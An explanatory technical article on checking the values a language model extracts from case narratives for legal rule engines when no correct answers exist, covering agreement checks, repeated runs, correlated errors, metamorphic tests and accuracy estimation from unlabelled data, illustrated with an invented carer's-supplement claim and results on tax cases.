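# Checking the facts a language model codes for a legal rule engine when no correct answers are available

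## How a case narrative becomes inputs to a legal rule engine

A legal rule engine is a computer program that applies an encoded statute to structured facts about a case and returns a legal result, such as whether a benefit is due or how much tax a person owes. Programmers write the statute as code once, but the program needs a new set of values (dates, amounts, yes/no findings) for every case. People have mostly supplied these values through forms and interviews. Increasingly, a language model supplies them by reading a written account of the case, called the case narrative. Lawyers can test the encoded statute on cases whose outcome they already know. The values for a new case are harder to test because nobody has yet worked out what they should be, and the program returns a result whether or not they are correct.

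The idea of running legislation as a program dates back to at least the 1970s. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) includes among the early examples TAXMAN, a 1977 system that reasoned over tax law. Another early example it gives is from 1986, when Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues wrote out the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language of logical rules and facts. Public bodies now use such engines routinely. OpenFisca is an open-source platform for coding tax and benefit law, and Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, lists the French benefits simulator Mes aides among OpenFisca's users.

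*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple models with rule engines, gives one reason to keep the rules separate instead of having a language model read the statute and the narrative and answer directly. On a portfolio of 100 agreements, a model working alone at a low effort setting handled single decisions well but failed to give an exact, complete list for any of six questions. When the model only read the documents and the rules derived the lists, an arrangement the catalogue calls "Model as Sensor", all ten test questions were answered correctly. Reading was the expensive step, costing 43.6 cents once for the portfolio, compared with 1.2 cents per question for the model alone. The rules also could not check whether the model had read the documents correctly, and the catalogue notes that "a fluent wrong reading looks like a right one".

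### What the engine takes in

An input is one named value that the engine needs. In OpenFisca, a programmer declares each input in advance. The example in OpenFisca's *Introducing an input variable* is a salary, which is a decimal number that belongs to a person and covers one month. PolicyEngine, whose software builds on OpenFisca, permits whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values, text, dates and choices from a fixed list. Catala is a programming language made for statutes, and its guide, *Legislative text implementation*, describes how it separates inputs from internal values and outputs and has types for values such as money. A coding is the full set of inputs that a model produces from one narrative.

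Prolog systems take facts instead of form fields. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, translated a simplified part of the US tax code into Prolog rules by hand, then translated short invented cases into facts built from 61 basic predicates. A wedding between Alice and Bob on 24 January 1993 becomes four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. The program answered every case correctly from the hand-written facts. But Holzenberger and colleagues warned that turning prose into facts needs real language understanding, and that "small mistakes can lead to catastrophic failure".

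Language models have since taken over the translating. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model turns the case text into Prolog facts and a Prolog solver combines them with the hand-coded statute. Given the query "How much tax should Alice pay in 2015?", the solver returns 14,000. The paper still calls translating natural language into formal logic a central bottleneck.

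A solver cannot correct a bad translation of the rules or the case facts. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis makes an eligibility engine, guarantee that the engine correctly evaluates a logical formula over typed applicant fields, but not that the formula itself is right. They use "garbage in, garbage out" for badly formalized rules, but it applies equally to badly coded applicant fields. The engine agreed with its reference rules on all 225 test scenarios, but the applicant's data was already sorted into fields in each one, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well a person or a model reads a case. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) makes the same distinction in regulatory compliance, between modelling a regulation as code and grounding that code in the facts of a case.

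### Mara's claim

An invented statute grants a carer's supplement for any year in which the claimant lived with a relative for at least 183 days, gave at least 20 hours of care a week, and earned under 15,000 including bonuses. Mara, a nurse, moved in with her father on 15 June 2025. She spent September on a course and came home at weekends. She gives him three hours of care a day. She earned 14,200 that year, plus a bonus of 1,500.

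| Input | Type | Basis in the narrative | Correct value | Test | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days lived with a relative in 2025 | whole number | moved in 15 June; September on a course, home at weekends | 200, 178 or 170 | at least 183 | only at 200 |
| Hours of care a week | number | three hours a day | 21 | at least 20 | yes |
| Earnings in 2025 with bonuses | amount | 14,200 plus 1,500 | 15,700 | under 15,000 | no |

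There are 200 days from 15 June to 31 December. Mara was home only on the eight weekend days in September 2025, so the total is 178 if only those days of September count and 170 if none do. The care figure describes an ordinary week, so if a statute tested each week separately, the care requirement would also be a problem for her in September. The claim fails on earnings whichever day count is right.

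In Prolog the whole engine and Mara's coding fit in a few lines:

```
supplement_due(P, Y) :-
    days_with_relative(P, Y, D), D >= 183,
    weekly_care_hours(P, Y, H), H >= 20,
    earnings(P, Y, E), E < 15000.

days_with_relative(mara, 2025, 200).
weekly_care_hours(mara, 2025, 21).
earnings(mara, 2025, 15700).
```

Suppose the model overlooks the bonus and writes 14,200 in the last line. With 200 days, the engine wrongly grants the supplement, even though the rule and every step of the inference are correct and 14,200 is an ordinary amount for that field. If the model also enters 178 days, the engine refuses the claim. That is the right result, so anyone who checked only results would pass the coding despite its wrong earnings.

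None of the three correct values appears in Mara's narrative, and each has to be calculated. The wrong earnings figure, 14,200, does appear there. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) describes the same difficulty in applying a tax statute, which it breaks into smaller tasks. A model can copy some values from the case text but has to work out others, often dollar amounts that require adding several incomes.

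### How an input goes wrong

Leaving out the bonus is an omission, and engines handle missing facts differently. According to OpenFisca's *Variables and formulas*, an unset input takes a default value, so an unset yes/no input called "student", with a default of false, is read as false. If the supplement's engine had a separate bonus field with a default of zero, a model could skip the bonus and the omission would not be visible. Prolog programs often treat whatever they cannot prove as false, which has much the same effect. Handschuh and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from "no", so a missing fact stays unknown until someone supplies it. That exposes an omission when a whole input is absent, but it would not help with Mara's earnings as the table has them, where the field holds a number that is too small.

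In a misreading, the model gets wrong a fact that is in the narrative. If it took Mara to be away at weekends when she was home, it would subtract eight days from 200 and enter 192, well over the threshold. An invention has no basis in the narrative. If the model deducted 1,800 in course fees that nobody had mentioned, her earnings would fall to 13,900.

Wrong units and wrong dates are more mundane errors, and they are easy to make. Three hours a day becomes a 3 in a field for weekly hours, or the move on 15 June is entered as 15 July, which loses thirty days. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error from a test in which several models encoded a simplified hospital insurance policy and nine claims in Prolog. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sometimes passed the date of the claim to a rule that needed the claimant's age, and errors of this sort left it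 with one correct answer out of nine in one trial. Its encodings of the claims also often held too little information to settle the question. The models wrote the policy rules as well as the claims, so the scores combine errors in both and don't give a separate rate for either. Declared types would have caught the date, which is not a number of years, but they would not catch the 3, because it is a valid number of hours.

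For September, a model can get every fact about the course right and still have to decide whether Mara "lived with" her father during the weeks she slept elsewhere. This is fact characterization, which means deciding which input value the narrated facts amount to under the statute's terms. Lawyers could reasonably disagree here. The answer is 200 days if a temporary absence leaves residence intact, 178 if only days at home count, and 170 if the course interrupts residence for the month.

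*Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with toy cases. The paper is about PROLEG, a Prolog-based system that models how Japanese judges decide civil cases on incomplete information. In one toy case, two people have collaborated for a while and are on good terms. They might count as friends under a first rule, their working together might trigger that rule's exception, or a second rule might govern them. One option the paper considers is to attach probabilities to the facts, for example 0.51 to the condition and 0.73 to the exception. This records the doubt, but somebody still has to decide the case. *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024) says more generally that facts translated from prose for PROLEG may not match its rules, and that nuances of wording can lead to a misapplied rule.

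A contested value and a simple mistake can also look identical. The strictest view of September gives 170 days, but so does counting September in full with the start date wrongly coded as 15 July. A reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell which happened.

### Early extraction, and how small errors add up

Researchers were trying to automate this step well before current language models. Nguyen, Toni and colleagues cite a 2008 framework by Nakamura and colleagues for turning legal sentences into logical form, and a 2010 tool by Lagos and colleagues that extracted events and the parties' roles in them for building a case. In 2022 Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, in *A Multi-Step Approach in Translating Natural Language into Logical Formula*, split the work for PROLEG much as later systems do. People wrote the rules, because some conditions of a legal rule appear only in the legal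 literature, and a language model translated the case descriptions into facts.

The training set had only 150 pairs of description and formula, written by experts and covering 15 scenarios and their variants. To make up for the small set, the team trained a second model to repair the first one's output, using 20,000 formulas that a program had damaged with stray capitals, split words and missing or swapped letters. The translation model alone matched the reference formula exactly 45% of the time, and the repair step raised that to 58%. The output scored 94% before repair and 97% after on a measure of how many characters it shared with the reference, in order. About half the formulas therefore still had errors even though nearly all the characters were correct, but some of those errors were only misplaced capitals.

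In a more serious error, a contract's date changed from 1995 to 2000 and the formula lost its last term. The repair model corrected neither mistake. A syntax check would have rejected the incomplete formula, but it would not have caught the wrong date, because 2000 is a valid year.

The gap between the two scores has a simple arithmetical cousin. Suppose a coding has 12 inputs and each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, so the share of codings with at least one error is

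$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.215,$$

or about 21.5%. Independence is doubtful in practice, since one misread date can spoil several inputs at once. With the same 2% per input, the share could be as low as 2%, if all the errors fell in the same few codings, and as high as 24%, if no coding ever had two. Under independence, getting wrong codings down to 1% would require each input to be wrong only about once in 1,200 times.

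### Why correct answers are scarce

A label is the correct value of an input or a result, as determined by a qualified person. Labels are expensive because qualified people are expensive to hire. A law professor vetted the cases that Holzenberger and colleagues wrote. Holzenberger and Van Durme made their later annotations entirely by hand, with regular guidance from a legal scholar. Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite the high cost of human annotation in legal reasoning as a reason for generating new test cases from old ones. The 2022 PROLEG team listed the shortage of professional annotators among its main obstacles.

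More money would not fully solve this. In live use, a caseworker who reads Mara's narrative closely enough to settle all three inputs no longer needs the model's coding, so labeling today's case requires the same work the model was meant to save. Labels on past cases are useful for showing how often a model errs on average, but they do not show which of today's codings is wrong. For September, there may be no label until a court or an agency rules on absences of that kind.

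### Checking without labels

A label-free check tests a coding without any labels for the case in hand. The main ones are these.

- An agreement check accepts a coding only if separately produced codings match, for instance three runs that all enter 15,700.
- A citation check requires a passage of the narrative for each value and tests whether the passage supports it.
- An irrelevant-edit check changes a detail that should not matter, such as Mara's profession, and requires the coding to stay the same.
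- A must-change edit alters a detail that should matter, such as the size of the bonus, and requires the right input to change with it.
- A paraphrase check rewords the narrative without changing its meaning and requires the same coding.
- A round-trip check turns the coding back into prose, codes that prose again, and compares the two codings.

When a coding fails, the system usually abstains, meaning it declines to give a value or result and passes the case to a person. But a wrong coding can also go undetected. For example, three runs may all drop the bonus. This is a shared error, in which two or more samples, models or methods reach the same wrong value. Handschuh and colleagues concede that, in their own pattern, a plausible wrong value that passes every measurable check still needs a second reader, a person or some cross-check.

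The catch rate of a check is the share of wrong codings that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct codings that it flags. Residual error is the share of accepted codings that are still wrong, and it depends on the other two and on how often the model errs to begin with. If a share *e* of all codings is wrong, the catch rate is *c* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

$$\text{residual error} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

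If 215 of 1,000 codings are wrong, as in the example of the 12 inputs, a hypothetical check with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 129 of the wrong codings and about 78 of the 785 correct ones. About 793 codings would pass, including 86 wrong ones, so the residual error would be about 11%, down from 21.5%. A person would have to review the other 207 or so, more than a third of which would be correct. With a better model that gets only 5% of codings wrong, the same check would leave a residual error of about 2.3%. A low residual error may therefore be due more to the model's accuracy than to the check.

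A high catch rate alone is weak evidence that a check works. A check that flagged 60% of codings at random would have catch and false-alarm rates of 60%, and residual error would stay at 21.5%. False alarms can even make a system worse than one with no check. When Handschuh and colleagues applied a strict quotation rule to a small open model of 8 billion parameters, the rule rejected correct values, and extraction scored 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

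Measuring how well a label-free check works still requires labels. Its catch rate is the share of known wrong codings that it flags, so someone must first establish which codings are wrong.

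## What theory says can be learned about errors without the right answers

Measuring a catch rate requires labels, but algebra shows what the catch rate of an agreement check depends on. Suppose a model codes a case, and then another run, another model or a person codes it again. Let *e* be the share of first codings that are wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the second coding matches the first when the first is wrong, and *r* the chance that it matches when the first is right.

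A wrong coding passes with probability *q*, so the catch rate is 1 − *q*. The false-alarm rate is 1 − *r*. With these values, the general formula for residual error becomes

$$\text{residual error} = \frac{eq}{eq + (1-e)r}.$$

With *e* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.95, 1,000 cases come out like this:

| *q* | Accepted and wrong | Accepted and right | Agreement rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 855 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
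| 0.60 | 60 | 855 | 91.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 855 | 95.0% | 10.0% |

When *q* reaches 0.95, wrong values are as repeatable as right ones, so the accepted codings are no more accurate on average than unchecked ones. If *q* were higher than *r*, they would be less accurate.

Without labels, the agreement rate is the only one of these figures that is observable, and here it rises as the check gets worse. It also does not determine the error rate. Agreement of 91.5% fits a model that is wrong 10% of the time with *q* = 0.6 and one that is wrong 30% of the time with *q* at about 0.83 equally well. With the second model, more than a quarter of the accepted codings would be wrong.

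For a yes/no input, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an exact formula for the gap between accuracy and agreement. The first coder's accuracy minus the agreement rate equals the second coder's error rate minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. If two coders are each wrong on 10% of cases, and both are wrong on 5%, they agree on 90%, which equals their accuracy. With the same error rates, they agree on only 82% if their errors are independent, and on every case if they get exactly the same cases wrong.

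### Running the same model again

A language model draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same narrative can differ. If the model usually adds Mara's bonus to her salary but omits it in one run out of ten, a second run after such an error will probably produce 15,700 and reveal the error. But if the model consistently treats "earnings" as salary alone, 14,200 is its most likely answer, the second run also produces 14,200, and *q* is close to 1.

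Real errors are presumably a mixture of settled misreadings, which every run repeats, and random slips. Suppose 100 of 1,000 codings are wrong, 55 because of misreadings and 45 because of slips that another run repeats one time in ten. A second run lets through all 55 misreadings and four or five of the slips, so *q* is about 0.6. A third run removes nearly all the remaining slips but none of the misreadings. If every run has to match, each new run also removes 5% of the surviving correct codings through its own slips. The error rate among the surviving codings is therefore 6.5% after one extra run, 6.4% after two, and 9.3% after ten. A majority vote over many runs would avoid losing correct codings, but 5.5% of all codings would still be wrong.

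Voting can even reduce accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies the common practice of sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most frequent answer. It notes that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong vote. If a model gives the right value in 40% of runs and the same wrong value in the other 60%, a vote over 65 runs is right only about 5% of the time.

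*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and isolated settled errors, where all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. A detector based on variation among the samples scored 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on others, where guessing would score 0.5. The score on settled errors could be below chance because right answers vary a little between runs and these wrong ones do not. Settled errors may not be rare. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that 60% of wrong answers in a test on financial questions were highly consistent.

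### Programs written separately

Having someone else produce the second coding seems likely to lower *q*. Software engineers applied the same idea decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. Some engineers also saw it as a way to test programs without an answer key, by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct.

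Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, objected that this depends on the versions failing independently. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed independence and had not checked the outputs on which the versions agreed, so they could have missed shared errors.

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two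 programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 tests with two or more failures, a figure that follows from the paper's test statistic.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes about mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the rest.

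Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the individual faults and leave the common ones. If language models improve in the same way, a better model would have a lower *e* but a higher *q*. With *r* still at 0.95, a model that is wrong 2% of the time with *q* = 0.6 has a residual error of 1.3%, no better than the 1.2% of a model that is wrong 10% of the time with *q* = 0.1.

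The experiment covered one small application, and Knight and Leveson said it did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some of the method's proponents criticized the experiment, and the two researchers accused them of misstating the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software.

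Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

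Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Coders of a legal case face a similar problem because they all read the same narrative and the same descriptions of the inputs. A vague description of "lived with", for example, can mislead all of them.

### Jurors who read the same evidence

In 1785 Condorcet proved that if jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a majority of three jurors is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 98.8% of the time.

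Jurors can make the same error without speaking to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists some causes that can affect all jurors, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat. Two language models coding the same narrative share at least the evidence.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how much this matters. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no evidence. In their model, the majority verdict of a growing jury approaches the best possible interpretation of the evidence but cannot improve on it. If the evidence would mislead even an ideal reader in 5% of cases, the majority's accuracy approaches 95% as the jury grows. Likewise, if Mara's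 narrative left out a second job, every careful coder would enter 15,700 and be wrong about what she earned.

Even this is optimistic for language models, because Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret any given evidence properly. A model that consistently misreads some evidence violates that assumption. *Jury Theorems* gives a more general result, in which jurors do well in some circumstances and badly in others. If they do well more often than badly, in a sense the theorem makes precise, the majority vote of a larger jury is still more likely to be right than that of a smaller one. But as the jury grows, the accuracy of its majority vote approaches the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

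Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put a number on the remaining error. In their model a yes/no vote depends partly on a factor common to all voters and partly on noise particular to each. The common factor produces a correlation *ρ* between the scores behind the votes. If each voter is right with probability *p*, above one half, then an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

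$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 90% of the time, the error falls from 10% to 0.5% if *ρ* is 0.25, but only to 4.9% if *ρ* is 0.6. As *ρ* approaches 1, a committee becomes no better than a single voter, and when Li and Hai resampled one model, their median estimate of *ρ* was 1.00. They also show that if errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a less complete majority. That is the committee's version of *q* exceeding *r*.

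Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the loss into an effective number of voters. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.21, ten voters carry about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. This figure does not predict how often the majority will be right.

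### Rules that link one answer to another

The editing and paraphrase checks compare codings of different narratives. They are forms of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for testing programs when nobody knows the correct output. Its central idea is the metamorphic relation, which specifies how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a certain way (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct square.

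Irrelevant-edit and paraphrase checks both use an invariance relation, in which the output must stay the same. A must-change edit uses a relation that specifies how the output must change. For example, adding 500 to the bonus should raise the earnings input by 500.

If two narratives have the same correct value, a model that codes both correctly must give them the same value. A difference therefore proves that at least one coding is wrong, but not which one. The model may code the original narrative correctly and the edited version incorrectly, and a person then has to review a correct coding. This counts as a false alarm, even though the check found a real error.

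But passing invariance tests does not show that a coder is correct. A coder that ignores the narrative and always enters 200 days, 21 hours and 15,700 would pass every irrelevant-edit and paraphrase test. It may be right about Mara, if a temporary absence leaves residence intact, but it would be wrong about nearly everyone else. Training a model only for invariance could push it towards this behaviour. A coder that reads everything carefully but always leaves out bonuses would also pass a test that changes Mara's profession.

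An edit that must change the answer exposes a coder that always gives the same answer, and changing the bonus exposes one that leaves bonuses out. But a coder that puts everyone's earnings 1,800 too low would still change its answer by the right amount after each edit. Checks of this kind test only the differences between answers, so they can't detect an error that shifts every answer equally. A narrative about someone with no income would reveal the error because the correct answer is obviously zero, but using that zero means supplying a label.

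The relation itself also has to be true for a violation to indicate an error. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models and found violations in 18% of cases on average. When they examined 937 violations by hand, about 62% were real errors. The other 38% were false alarms, which can occur when a paraphrase shifts the meaning or when two different outputs are both acceptable. That 38% is a share of the violations examined, not a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of error-free cases that were flagged.

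Similar rules can link the inputs within one coding. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use logical constraints, such as classes that exclude one another, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. They reason that if predictions break a constraint, at least one of them must be wrong. If the supplement's engine also required Mara's move-in date, a coding with 15 June and 230 days would have to contain an error, because only 200 days of the year remained. A coding with 15 July and 170 days would satisfy the constraint but still have the wrong date.

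### A wrong convention, applied consistently

Suppose a model treats any month with a residential course as a break in residence, and so enters 170 days for Mara in every run and after every rewording. A court later rules on whether such a course interrupts residence for the month. The model's earlier codings and the results of every check on them would be the same whichever way the court ruled, but the ruling would determine whether the model was right about all these claims or wrong about all of them.

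Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two different states of the world produce the same data, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart. Platanios and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can measure consistency but not correctness. If a second model used a different convention, its disagreement with the first would alert a person to the question but would not show which model was right.

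For yes/no inputs, the rate of agreement alone can't show whether coders are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two coders who make errors independently will agree on 82% of cases whether each is wrong 10% of the time or 90% of the time. Any method that works from agreement therefore needs some outside reason to think the coders are usually right.

### Estimating accuracy from the outputs alone

Given such a reason, we can estimate coders' error rates from how often they agree. Platanios states that for the estimate to be exact, there must be at least three coders, their errors must be independent, and most of them must do better than chance.

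The calculation is short for a yes/no input. Let coder *i* have error rate $e_i$, and write $m_i = 1 - 2e_i$, which is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that guesses. Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ therefore satisfies $2a_{ij} - 1 = m_i m_j$. Three coders give three such equations, and solving them for the first coder gives

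$$m_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose coders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, coders 1 and 3 on 66%, and coders 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $m_1^2$ is 0.64, so $m_1$ is 0.8 and the first coder is wrong 10% of the time. The same method gives error rates of 20% for the second coder and 30% for the third. The negative square roots would give 90%, 80% and 70%, and we can rule those out only by assuming that most coders do better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product structure, which also appears in the covariances between classifiers, to handle larger groups.

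An older method also covers inputs with more than two possible values. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when the true response is unknown. The model gives each observer a table of how often that observer records each value when the truth is some other value. A program can start from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority answer. It then repeatedly estimates how likely each possible true value is, given the observers' answers and current error rates, and re-estimates the error rates from those likelihoods. The standard version assumes that observers err independently once the true value is fixed.

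When models make the same errors, these methods can badly underestimate error rates. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no findings. All three are wrong together on 8% of findings, and their remaining errors are independent. Any two of the models then agree about 96.1% of the time, and the three-coder formula gives each model an error rate of 2.0%, a fifth of the true rate.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in a paper with the same title as the 2017 one, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, produced estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real data sets. Their approach doesn't have to assume strict independence, because it can look for the explanation with the least dependence between coders. The 2017 method, which uses logical constraints, was about as accurate on four data sets. Despite these good results, searching for the least dependence would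 not help with the three models above. An explanation with no dependence at all fits their agreement rates exactly, so the search would still give 2%.

### What a few labels add

A hundred labelled cases would show that estimate to be wrong, because they would contain about ten errors per model instead of two. A handful would rule out the mirror-image solution, in which the coders are mostly wrong. A label settles the most cases when a model follows a consistent convention. If a court rules on a single absence like Mara's, its ruling settles every other case where the model made the same choice.

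People already review the disagreements, but those reviews don't reveal how many wrong codings are accepted. Checking a random sample of accepted codings gives an estimate of the residual error, the share of them that are wrong. If a reviewer finds 13 errors among 200, the estimate is 6.5%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. If the reviewer finds no errors among 300, residual error is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the sample resembles future cases.

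Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample before trusting a consistency filter in a new field. Hossain and colleagues use a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes that judges share, and choose a voting rule before applying it to new data.

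## Experiments on agreement between independent codings

SARA, a set of invented tax cases that Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020, has known answers, so it can be used to measure what share of errors an agreement check catches. In 276 of the cases, the question is whether a section of the tax code applies, and in 100 it is how much tax a person owes. The team made those 100 by combining random pairs of the yes/no cases and removing contradictions by hand. The narratives are about four sentences long, and the tax owed ranges from nothing to more than $2.2 million.

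In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2026), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme had several language models code the 100 tax cases into Prolog facts. For each case, a small model picked the five most similar of the other 99. The coding model received those five cases, their hand-written facts and the hand-written statute rules, and wrote facts for the new case. A Prolog engine then applied the rules and computed the tax. If the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system abstained. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

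In the checked version, the same model coded the case twice from the same prompt and examples, and the answer was accepted only if both runs gave the same tax.

| Model | One run: right / wrong / abstained | Two matching runs | Wrong answers caught | Right answers lost | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 5 / 14 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 87 | 8.4% → 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86 / 9 / 5 | 84 / 6 / 10 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 86 | 9.5% → 6.7% |
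| o3 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 74 / 8 / 18 | 5 of 13 | 7 of 81 | 13.8% → 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 / 18 / 4 | 73 / 9 / 18 | 9 of 18 | 5 of 78 | 18.8% → 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 / 16 / 44 | 20 / 3 / 77 | 13 of 16 | 20 of 40 | 28.6% → 13.0% |

Jurayj and colleagues report totals, not case-by-case results, so the numbers caught and lost are differences between totals. They are exact only if the single run was also one of the two runs in the two-run system.

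For each of the first four models, the second run removed between a third and a half of the wrong answers and 2% to 9% of the right ones. Across all four, it removed 20 of 48 wrong answers and 20 of 332 right ones. In the agreement formula, *q* was around 0.6, so a wrong answer was more likely than not to recur in the second run. The samples are very small, though. For GPT-4.1, the second run caught three of eight wrong answers, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Pooling the models helps less than it seems to, because they all coded the same 100 cases.

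DeepSeek-R1 had by far the highest catch rate, 81%, but it also lost half its right answers. Its programs failed to produce an answer in 44 of 100 cases. If the second program failed that often regardless of the first, those failures alone would remove 44% of both the right and the wrong answers.

Two different mistakes will seldom lead to the same dollar figure, so most of the wrong answers that survived probably came from one mistake made twice. The same paper's direct calculations, in which the models read the statutes and the case and worked out the tax in prose without Prolog, support this. GPT-5 got 24 cases wrong this way, and a second direct calculation cut that to 9 while losing only 3 of 76 right answers. Across the five models, repeating a direct calculation caught 54% to 81% of the errors, probably because slips in arithmetic vary from run to run. A rule engine doesn't make those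 slips, so the errors that remain when it does the arithmetic are more often misreadings, which the model repeats. A repeat-run check that performs well on general question answering may therefore perform worse on codings.

### More runs of the same model

Adding runs or requiring stricter agreement among them seems to help only a little. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required consistency from 50% to 100%, the rate of consistent but wrong answers fell from 7.2% to 5.05%.

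*Same Scores, Different Decisions*, by a different team (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 93 contracts. Each model had to decide whether a contract supported a given statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. It received twelve requests about the same statement for each contract, in four formats, three times each. The task resembles coding a single input with three permitted values. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy figures and treat any one of the twelve responses as the coding to check.

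| Model | Unanimous answers | Wrong among them | Approximate catch rate | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 17 (20%) | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 11 (14%) | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8 (11%) | 57% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 6 (8%) | 58% | 11% |

Jev is a "decision model", which chooses among permitted answers and writes no text. Of the four models, it was unanimous most often but least reliable when unanimous, so ranking them by how often they agreed with themselves would have put the least accurate model first.

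Better models may not make fewer of the errors that repeat in every run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors that were the same in all fifteen samples stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent. The models are now old, and answering general knowledge questions is a different task from coding facts for a rule engine. But if the pattern holds for codings, a second run will catch a smaller share of the errors as models improve.

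### A second answer by a different method

Jurayj and colleagues also paired a coding with a direct calculation by the same model. Both methods use the same narrative and model, but the direct calculation uses neither the Prolog rules nor the coded examples.

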